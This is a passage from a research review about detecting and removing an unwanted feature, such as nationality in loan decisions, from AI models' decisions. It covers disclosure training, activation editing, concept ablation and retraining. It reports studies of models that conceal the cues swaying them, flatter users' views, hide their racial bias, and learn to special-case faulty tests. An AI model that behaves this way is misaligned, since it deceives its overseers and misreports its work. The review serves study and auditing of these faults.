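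Model size helps to some extent. On unfamiliar cues, the 235-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family both started with a combined score of 35%. After training, the smaller model reached 61% and the larger one 70%. But the larger model did not clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter version, so further increases in size may add little.

Whether a model admits tailoring its answer to the user also depends on where it gets the information about the user's views. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, without training them to disclose. The models received information about the user's views, then answered questions on contested topics, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. All 15 were less likely to state that they were tailoring the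 answer when this information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the user's views from raw material instead of reading a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

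These results bear on the loan case because a deployed system is likely to encounter nationality as a detail in a file that doesn't recommend an answer. The cues in the training studies mostly point to an answer or rule one out. Researchers still need to test whether a model trained on those cues would report the influence of a single word in an application.

Another method transfers further but damages the model. Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to admit factual errors when asked about them. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) reports that questioning models trained this way could also reveal hidden objectives, with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for a model without this training. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4.1. When the training used wrong answers supplied by the researchers, the honesty transferred well, but the model got 48%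 of questions wrong in a factual set that the original model had answered correctly. Using the model's own mistakes reduced the error rate to 11%, close to the original model's 9% on a retest, but the honesty transferred poorly. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method, which uses supplied answers, is suitable only for auditing a model, not for producing one to deploy.

### Reporting a cause or repeating a phrase

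Another model wrote the admissions used in verbalization fine-tuning, so Llama may have learned when to produce a certain kind of sentence without learning to report what influenced it. If the mere presence of a cue triggered the admissions, they would appear about equally often whether or not the cue made a difference. But in tests with unfamiliar cues before the reward training, Llama admitted influence in 43% of the cases where the cue made a difference and in 3% of the cases where it didn't, so the admissions carried real information about whether a cue had influenced it.

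This became less true as the reward training went on. Balanced accuracy, which averages those two rates, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, because the model had begun to admit influence almost every time. Guessing would give 50%. By the end, the cue determined nearly every answer, so a model that always admitted influence would nearly always be right. The 94% disclosure rate is therefore useful for monitoring in that setting, but weak evidence that the model can tell when a cue matters. The admissions also became vaguer. Early ones often named the answer the model would otherwise have favoured, while later ones mostly just mentioned a hint.

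Counterfactual simulation training provides better evidence, since a stock phrase could hardly produce 87% detection with so few false alarms. The model might still have learned which cues tend to sway it, without access to what happened in the particular case. An auditor may not mind, because an explanation that lets a reader predict the decision is faithful either way. But a learned association is less likely to carry over to a new feature, and the poor results on dissuading cues are consistent with this.

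Admitting a bad reason could also make a model more likely to act on it. The loan model's reasoning largely determined its recommendation, and a model that writes that it will follow the professor may then do so partly because it has written this. The admission would be true, but the training would have created some of the reliance it describes. The slight rise in reliance after verbalization fine-tuning is consistent with this, though it could have other explanations. Turpin and colleagues raise the related risk that, on harder tasks, reasoning openly about shortcuts could lead a model to find some it would otherwise have missed.

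### Whether admission is enough without correction

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt includes the user's view that the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, reasoning that this was a minor matter. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. The explanation is much better, but the user still gets an answer that the model's own reasoning contradicts.

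This is how the method is meant to work. Hase and Potts take no position on which evidence a model should use, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The argument for the method is that nobody can correct a problem they don't know about. Turpin and colleagues argue that even a low disclosure rate helps, because a single admission can lead a developer to the other cases. But after the reward training, the model that had learned to ignore cues never disclosed its reliance on three of the five unfamiliar ones, so its reasoning gave developers no such lead for those three.

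A developer could use the admissions to find and fix the flaw in the reward, then retrain the model. An operator could discard answers that come with an admission, or send those cases to a person. Turpin and colleagues warn against penalising admissions in training, which can teach a model to hide its reasons. They consider the best use of admissions an open question, but all the uses they suggest involve correcting something, which supports disclosure only as a first step.

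In the lender example, nationality determines 200 of 1,000 decisions. With a disclosure rate of 94%, the explanations would identify 188 of them. If staff reconsidered those 188 without regard to nationality, 12 decisions would still be affected by it, compared with all 200 if nobody read the explanations. The model's undisclosed reliance is 1.2% of decisions in both cases, so a good score on that measure doesn't show that anyone has acted. Applicants may not be able to act on the disclosure, because an admission in the reasoning is often missing from the final answer.

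The value of an admission alone depends on why the feature is off limits. If a model's explanation shows that it used a leaked answer in a test of its abilities, the evaluator can throw out the result, and little harm is done. But a lender that admits to rejecting people because of their nationality is still discriminating against them. In that case, disclosure is defensible as a temporary measure while the lender works on its decisions, provided that someone with the authority to change a decision reads the admission before the rejection goes out.

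## Removing the feature from the model

A lender that wants to correct its decisions could stop the model from using nationality and leave the rest of what it has learned intact. People who favour this approach hold that the decision is what wrongs the applicant, so the repair should change the decision in every affected case, whether or not anyone reads the explanation. The approach also needs little or no retraining, so a lender can try it on a model that another company built if it has access to the model's internal workings.

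The lender could consider two easier repairs first. It could delete nationality from each application, but proxies for it would remain. It could also instruct the model to ignore nationality, which works in simple tests but can fail in realistic ones. Feature removal, also called feature unlearning, instead limits what the model can do with the information after reading it.

### Finding a direction and editing it

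Each layer of a language model turns every piece of the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. One can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving the point in one direction may make the model treat an applicant as more likely to be Canadian.

To find such a direction, researchers collect the activations for many applications from Canadians and many similar ones from Americans. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the direction v. They can also train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use the direction in which its score rises fastest.

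If h is the model's activations for some piece of text, the product v·h (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) gives the position of h along v. The edit moves that position to a fixed target, t:

h′ = h − (v·h − t)v

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 0.5. A Canadian's application produces h = (2, 1). Its position along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 1.5 above the target. Subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.9, 1.2), gives h′ = (1.1, −0.2), whose position along v is 0.5.

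Now suppose an otherwise identical American application produces (0.2, −1.4), with a position of −1. The formula also turns this into (1.1, −0.2). Later layers receive the same numbers for both applicants, so they can't treat them differently. This works perfectly only because the two applications differ along v alone, which is unlikely in a real model.

The simplest target is zero, but activations near zero may be unlike anything the model normally produces. A common alternative is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. In the example, if Canadians average 2 and Americans average −1, the midpoint is 0.5.

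### Testing the edit on hiring decisions

The best evidence on language models comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview job candidates, using real CVs from IT workers. They changed only the names and pronouns on each CV to signal whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

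The instructions seemed to work in bare prompts. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

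Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's text included passages about diversity, which might have explained this, but deleting them left gaps of similar size.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the commercial models had to write a brief justification before answering, the gap in the Meta test disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that written reasoning solved the problem.

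The reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race and gender, and found neither mentioned as a factor. In one pair, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government and the military were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. The loan model treated the $1,090 shortfall similarly.

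The researchers then edited the activations of the four open models at every layer and every position in the text. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, invented scenarios, so the CVs also tested whether the directions carried over to new material. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who roughly halved the racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit carried over poorly between prompt templates.

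The edit also worked on CVs without names, where the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other ways, but the researchers had derived the race direction from other material, so the edit's success suggests that the models were largely inferring race. If a model instead favoured a college for its own sake, removing the race direction would probably do little.

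The table shows two possible side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
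| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general knowledge was small except in the smallest model. The Gemma-3 models were also the most fragile in early trials, where moving the positions to zero instead of the midpoint left them unable to give valid answers.

The acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, and in the bare prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no rate moved by more than 1.8 points. But if half the candidates are White, raising their rate by 12 points would lift the average by only 6, and doing the same for men would add another 6. Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point increase therefore seems too large to come from closing the gaps alone, and the edit may have made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would need to check that the edited model still picks good candidates,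 because a test of general knowledge doesn't measure that.

The results also leave some doubt about how much the model still relies on race, since race can change individual decisions in opposite directions that cancel out and leave a gap near zero. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts left out detailed job descriptions. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make this kind of edit, because it can't access the model's activations.

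### When a direction carries something else

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) had already tried the same formula on image classifiers. One of the networks classified photographs of skin lesions. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only beside one type of harmless mole, so a plaster could lead the network to classify a cancer as harmless. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect plasters from the network's activations and used that classifier's direction as v. For t, they used the average position of images without plasters.

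To test the edit, Anders and colleagues added the plaster direction to the activations for every image. At one layer, this reduced the average probability assigned to the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the edit restored it to 0.96. The test is partly circular because the edit removes the same direction they had added, which it could do even if that direction had little to do with plasters. They recognised this and also mapped which parts of each photograph influenced the prediction. In the examples they show from a deeper layer, the edit reduced the influence of the plasters and increased that of the moles.

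The edit worked less well on a network that classified faces as male or female. This network had learned to associate shirt collars with men, so it could misclassify a woman who wore one. Few of the women in the data wore collars, so the researchers had to learn the collar direction from photographs of men. The direction also responded to uncovered ears and, in photographs of women, sometimes to long hair or a pearl necklace.

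At the deepest layer tested, the edit was least precise for women, the group it was meant to help. It corrected 3.1% of the network's mistakes on women but introduced mistakes on 0.9% of the women the network had previously classified correctly. Because the network was 94% accurate to begin with, the second percentage applied to many more photographs, and overall accuracy fell.

The formula leaves other concepts unchanged only if their directions are at right angles to v. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this condition on skin-lesion photographs and found that it often did not hold. For example, a direction for bright reflections on the skin also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may be relevant to the diagnosis. Removing the directions for reflections, plasters and pen marks from every image reduced one network's accuracy on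 images with none of these artefacts from 83.3% to 61.0%, and another's from 85.3% to 51.5%.

A direction can also miss much of what it is meant to capture. Bareeva and colleagues pasted reflections onto clean images and compared the resulting change in activations with their estimated directions, on a scale where 1 means an exact match. The direction from an ordinary linear classifier scored 0.34, and one from a newer method scored 0.62. Removing all three directions from the first network did a lot of damage, but it reduced the share of the prediction that an attribution tool assigned to the artefacts only from 9.1% to 8.2%.

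The researchers' solution is to edit the activations only when a detector finds an artefact in the image. This kept the first network's accuracy on clean images at 83.0% and the second's at 83.5%. But the detector can miss artefacts. When the researchers put a reflection on every test image, a third network was 20.1% accurate without the edit and 56.8% accurate with the edit always on, but only 27.6% accurate when the edit depended on the detector.

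Conditional correction therefore suits accidental features of the data, such as pen marks on an X-ray, where most cases are clean and need no correction. It would help the lender less, because every applicant has a nationality. A detector for nationality would trigger the edit almost every time, along with any damage the edit does to other features.

### Changing a single weight

A narrower edit might do less damage. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, changed one of the millions of weights in an image classifier. They copied the network and retrained only the final layer of the copy to recognise the unwanted feature, such as whether a bird is in front of water or land. They then found the connection in that layer that contributed most to recognising the feature, and changed its weight in the original network.

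The new weight turns the network's decision boundary at right angles to its old position, and every other weight stays the same. A full turn can be too much, so the method has an adjustable setting that mixes the old weight with the new one. The table shows the results on three standard tests. The worst group is the one the network classified least accurately, such as blond men in a test where most blond people in the training data were women. The average figures are calculated from the gaps between average and worst-group accuracy that Hakemi and colleagues report.

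| Task | Unwanted feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 75.3% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 48.8% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| Cat or dog | Surroundings | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose sharply in every test, while average accuracy fell by about 5 points in two of them. That may well be a good trade, since a model can reach a high average by using the background to classify typical cases. But an operator should expect average accuracy to fall and be ready to explain why.

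The best setting of the dial was 65% of the full change for hair colour, 13% for the birds and far less for the cats and dogs. Past that setting, a different group had the lowest accuracy. To find the best setting, an operator has to know how accurate the network is for each group, which requires some examples labelled for the unwanted feature.

The method also depends on the network having a connection used mostly for that feature. In one test, the researchers took a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and tried to remove its ability to classify each digit in turn. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares most of its shape with 8. Nationality may be similarly hard to separate in a language model that also has to handle addresses, currencies and foreign qualifications.

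### How removal can make decisions worse

Even completely removing a feature can do harm. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for a simple kind of model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They compared a model trained with an irrelevant feature to one trained without it. The other features fully determined the correct answer, so the irrelevant one added no information. Removing it did harm because there was too little training data to learn how all the other features mattered.

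This version of the argument uses loan features in place of the paper's abstract ones. Suppose an applicant's true score is 2 × income + 2 × savings + 2 × years in the job. The only training example is a person with an income of 1 and zero for the other two features, so their score is 2. An irrelevant feature happens to equal income + 2 × savings − 2 × years in the job, so its value for this person is 1.

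Of all the weights that fit the data, training of this kind picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Without the irrelevant feature, the model learns a score of 2 × income and ignores savings and years in the job. With the feature, it puts a weight of 1 on income and 1 on the irrelevant feature, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its score is then 2 × income + 2 × savings − 2 × years in the job.

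The second model happens to be right about savings but is badly wrong about years in the job. Removing the irrelevant feature therefore makes predictions worse for applicants who differ mainly in savings and better for those who differ mainly in time in the job. Khani and Liang also proved that balancing the data so that the feature is unrelated to the correct answer doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will help.

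The same pattern appeared in practice. One network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, and the unwanted feature was whether they wore earrings. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. But accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings alone. In a test on abusive comments, hiding words for identity groups made the model 40 points worse at recognising abusive comments that contained the word "gay", and 19 points better at recognising harmless ones.

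Removing one unwanted feature can also make a model rely more on another. If two such features carry similar information, training spreads the weight between them, and removing one shifts weight to the other. In a worked example by Khani and Liang, the remaining feature's weight rises from two thirds to 1. When they removed information about hair colour from the lipstick network, it also became somewhat easier to mislead with earrings.

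Khani and Liang also found that the harm shrinks as training data grows, and that retraining the lipstick model on extra examples labelled by the original one recovered most of the lost accuracy. Large language models train on far more data, and most of those that Karvonen and Marks edited lost little general knowledge. Hakemi and colleagues show that the group that the original model served worst can gain the most from removal. These later studies edited finished models, whose other weights could not adjust, so the mechanism that Khani and Liang describe may not apply directly.

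Removing some features might make the model rely more on others. Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender together and found small gaps for both, but they didn't test age, disability or pregnancy. An employer that makes this edit should therefore run counterfactual tests on those features before and after the change.

### Blocking a concept during training

A permanent edit, and any damage it does, affects every future case. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the concept only during training. While the model learns a new task, the method removes the concept's directions from its activations, both when the model produces an answer and when the training process calculates how to adjust the weights. The model can't improve its score by using the concept, so it has to learn the task another way. After training, the developer lifts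 the block, and the model runs without any edit.

A lender could use this method when adapting a general model to its own past decisions, if it suspected those decisions favoured one nationality. The method requires further training, so it is better suited to preventing a bad reason than to repairing a model that already has one. Using a model's internal activity to steer training is also disputed because it may make that activity less useful for later audits.

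The comparison by Riché, Tan and colleagues in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) is not especially encouraging. They trained models on data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, then measured how much of each the models showed on new prompts. In one test, the data consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful more generally. The unwanted traits in other tests included flattery and hate speech.

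Averaged over nine such tests, concept ablation did worse than the methods that best balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one. Several of those methods supply the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards, which puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. The new method from Riché and colleagues does this with a removable set of extra weights that already produces the trait. In a test with a model not previously trained to follow instructions, only versions of this method even partly suppressed flattery.

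The averages are very uncertain and the ranking varied considerably between tests, so the comparison doesn't rule out concept ablation for a particular use. The traits were also broad habits of behaviour, whereas a lender wants to remove the influence of one fact about an applicant. Testing such decisions directly would be more informative. The tests should also check what happens after the developer lifts the block, because the model can then use the concept again, and further training on biased decisions could teach it to do so.

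## Retraining the model to decide on other grounds

Stopping a model from using nationality doesn't teach it to weigh income properly. If the model relied on nationality instead of learning what makes a loan safe, removing nationality leaves it with little basis for a decision, and it may give more weight to whatever features remain, as Khani and Liang found. People who favour retraining therefore argue that a repair has to supply acceptable reasons as well as remove the bad one.

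A lender could do this by changing the data, adding or reweighting examples so that nationality is no longer correlated with approval. It could change the training target (the answers the model learns to reproduce), for instance by having staff decide old applications again without seeing nationality. Or it could keep the data and the answers the same and penalise the model during training whenever an explanation shows that nationality influenced the result. A lender can combine these methods, and the example below suggests that it will often have to.

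### What the old decisions teach

Suppose a lender's past scores depended only on nationality. Each applicant's score was y = 3z, where z is 1 for Canadians and −1 for Americans, so Canadians scored 6 points higher. There were equal numbers of each. The lender deletes nationality from the data and fits a new linear model to the same scores. One remaining input is a postcode variable, p, which is 1 in mostly Canadian areas and −1 in mostly American ones. It matches nationality for 90% of applicants.

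The weight on p that fits the old scores best, by least squares, is the average of p × y divided by the average of p². Since p is always 1 or −1, p² is always 1. The product p × y is 3 when the postcode matches and −3 when it doesn't, so the weight is:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4

The new model gives 2.4 to everyone in a mostly Canadian area and −2.4 to everyone else. Canadians average 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.1 × 2.4 = 1.92, and Americans average −1.92. The resulting gap of 3.84 is 64% of the original, even though the model never receives anyone's nationality. The change also hurts the one Canadian in ten who lives elsewhere, whose score falls from 3 to −2.4. As with redlining, a counterfactual test that changed only nationality would find no effect on the score.

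Adding acceptable inputs to the model wouldn't help. If income was unrelated to the old scores, its best weight is zero, however relevant it is to repayment. Deleting the postcode as well would narrow the gap, but real applications contain many weak proxies for nationality, such as employers and schools, and a model may infer nationality better from a combination of them than from any one alone.

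Reweighting fails here too. It gives more influence to cases that break the pattern, but every Canadian scored 3, so there are no such cases.

Retraining on new answers does solve the problem. Suppose staff rescore the applications and give each one a score of 2 × income, and income is unrelated to postcode. Refitting the model on the same inputs then gives income a weight of 2 and postcode a weight of zero. Shortening the list of inputs removed one way of reproducing the old decisions, but the model was still learning to reproduce them.

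Real decisions usually mix good and bad reasons, which makes the problem harder to see. If the old score was 2 × income + 3 × nationality, refitting without nationality gives 2 × income + 2.4 × postcode, where postcode stands in for nationality. The new model still uses income sensibly and agrees well with past practice. Good answers to train on can also be hard to obtain. Repayment records exist only for people the lender approved, so a lender that rejected every American has none for Americans. Staff who decide old cases again may have biases of their own.

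### Removing concepts, with and without retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested a problem similar to the postcode one, using photographs. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts people can understand, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and then computes its answer from those scores. A user can read the list of concepts and delete any that shouldn't matter.

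Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion alone can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied on the deleted ones so heavily that it can't do the task without them.

Their remedy uses the deleted concepts to set the weight of each training image. The original model scores every training image on those concepts. The method then makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between, say, beaches and waterbirds. A small classifier learns to distinguish shuffled pairs of label and concept scores from original ones. If it gives an image's pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image's weight is η / (1 − η).

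For example, suppose a dataset has 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 45 on land and 5 on water. Shuffling would produce about 25 of each combination. A waterbird on land is therefore five times as common in the shuffled data as in the original, so η is 5/6 and the weight is 5. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. After weighting, each combination counts as 25 images, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

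The full method also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into the typical images, for instance adding bamboo to a waterbird on water. Six people chose which concepts to delete from two kinds of model. The table shows accuracy on the group each model classified worst, for the bird photographs and for MetaShift, another dataset with misleading associations.

| | Birds, PIP-Net | Birds, Post-hoc CBM | MetaShift, PIP-Net | MetaShift, Post-hoc CBM |
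|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then retrained on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then retrained with new weights | 74.2% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 87.3% |
| Removed, then retrained with new weights and blended images | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts to draw on, while Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30. This is the best evidence here for the view that removal leaves a gap in what the model can use to decide.

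Models retrained on the same photographs replaced the removed background features with similar ones. For PIP-Net, this erased most of the small gain from removal. For Post-hoc CBM, the original model's main concepts for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake". After removal and ordinary retraining, they included "water", and "bamboo" had appeared among those for landbirds. After retraining with the full method, the top five concepts for each class were all features of birds.

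The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on birds had a standard deviation of about 16 points between sessions. Guessing between two answers would score about the same, so the repaired model still performs poorly on the worst-served group. In a further test on celebrity photographs, where a language model chose the concepts to delete, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

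A lender using this method would give extra weight to the Americans it had approved and the Canadians it had rejected. If there were only a handful of these applicants, the new model would depend heavily on whatever else they had in common.

### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a way to build the correction into training itself. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term for bad reasons:

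L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The sum before λ₁ rewards right answers, since it is small when the model gives high probability to the correct outcomes. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct outcome and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to outcome k.

The λ₁ term penalises wrong reasons. Its derivative, the input gradient, serves as the explanation. It measures how fast the model's log probabilities would change if xₙⱼ, the value of feature j in case n, changed slightly. A person fills in table A with 1 wherever a feature should be irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. Squaring penalises influence in either direction.

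The last part penalizes large model weights, θ, which is common practice and is unrelated to reasons. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

A lender would put a 1 in the nationality column for every applicant. If the model's predictions then changed steeply with nationality, the loss would rise, and training could lower it only by changing how the model calculates its decisions. Penalizing the explanation can change the decision because the gradient, unlike a rejection letter, comes from the same weights that produce the decision. Ross and colleagues state explicitly that this assumes the explanation describes the model faithfully.

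That assumption could fail for nationality, because a gradient describes small changes and an applicant's nationality jumps from one value to another. A neural network's output could be flat around "Canadian" and around "American" but still differ greatly between them. The penalty would then be close to zero even though nationality still determined the decision, so a lender would also need a counterfactual test.

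Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After they marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on digits without patches. They penalised the model's use of the patches rather than deleting them because a person's marks may be wrong, and a penalty still lets the model use a marked feature if the evidence for it is strong.

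They also noted that λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by checking accuracy on data kept out of training, but if that data contains the same shortcut, a model that uses it scores higher. They recommended raising λ₁ until the terms for answers and reasons are about equal in size. When λ₁ was far above that level, the model did no better than guessing.

### Better-looking explanations and better decisions

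Results on real medical images were much less encouraging. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data with a built-in shortcut. For the heart task, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two image collections, and in testing the proportions were reversed. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They compared several ways of making a network rely mainly on the relevant part of the image.

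The table gives two scores for each approach. The first is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the overlap between the network's attribution map and the region it was supposed to use, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Heart: ranking | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: ranking | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
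| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Training on images with the background scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for internal features that change when the background is scrambled | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| The penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several approaches improved the predictions and some improved the maps, but one often improved without the other. The network that predicted pneumonia best had the worst map. On the heart task, the approach that improved the map most improved the ranking only slightly. Across all the networks trained on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no strong relationship between the prediction and map scores, although there had been a clear one on artificial images.

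Penalising reliance on the background could also do harm when there was no shortcut to remove. When the pneumonia data had no link between the disease and the direction of the X-ray, ordinary training scored 0.76, while the method that had scored best with the shortcut present scored 0.60. The study used small samples and very large differences between training and test data, so the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. But an operator who retrains a model until its attribution maps look right has only weak evidence that its decisions have improved.

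One likely cause is that a map shows where a network looks but not what it uses there. For *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) built a dataset in which one class of image always contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always grey in the training images. A map that highlights the cube is correct whether the network has learned "cube" or "grey". Correcting the maps raised test accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The researchers then used a model that first lists each object's shape, colour, size and material, and corrected which properties it relied on. Its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. On a larger version of the dataset, correcting the maps raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

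The original penalty, from Ross and colleagues, has not done well in more recent tests either. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained small networks on simple drawings, such as foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then showed them only the heads to check whether they had learned the intended rule. The penalty beat training on labels alone in only 5 of 14 comparisons. With 100 training images, evenly split, the networks scored 62.3% with labels alone and 60.6% with the penalty.

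Tao and Shokri offer two explanations. The first is that attribution is often a poor guide to what a network uses. The second is that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so training settles on a bad compromise. They also argue that penalising a wrong reason doesn't teach the model the right one, since it can switch to another wrong reason. Their own method alternates between ordinary training and a step that adjusts an added layer so that the features of the whole picture resemble those of the important region alone. It scored 81.3% in the same test. However, none of these 14 comparisons involved a planted shortcut, and the training sets had at most 1,000 images. Where the shortcut is known, Tao and Shokri think it simpler to remove it from the data and train on what is left. That works for a grey patch but not for a nationality with many proxies.

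Penalties that don't name the bad feature are riskier still. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied general penalties on a model's weights, for cases where nobody has labelled which features are shortcuts. One common type favours models that use few features. If a shortcut carries the same information as a legitimate feature, this penalty may keep the shortcut and drop the legitimate one. Another type shrinks the weights on both, so the model also relies less on the legitimate feature. A lender that suspects its model but doesn't know which features are responsible therefore can't count on a stronger general penalty to remove only the shortcuts.

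### Correct answers that taught cheating

An experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) suggests that even if the lender does everything the postcode example called for, and every answer in the new training data is correct, this may not be enough if the model also learns from written reasoning.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so the only way to pass them all was to cheat by writing a special case for that test. The experiment had three steps:

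1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. They threw out every response that cheated, leaving only honest solutions.
3. They trained the model on these honest solutions, but with the instruction to cheat deleted from the prompt.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the prompt during training, cheating fell, as expected from training on honest work.

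The difference seems to come from the reasoning that preceded the honest code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected the wrong answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the error, then wrote the correct function. Training on such a text with the instruction removed teaches the model to consider cheating unprompted.

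Azarbal checked many of the 146 training examples by hand for cheating that had slipped through the filter, and removed two or three special cases that the automated judge had missed. An earlier version of the experiment used multiple-choice answers, which needed no judge, and gave the same result.

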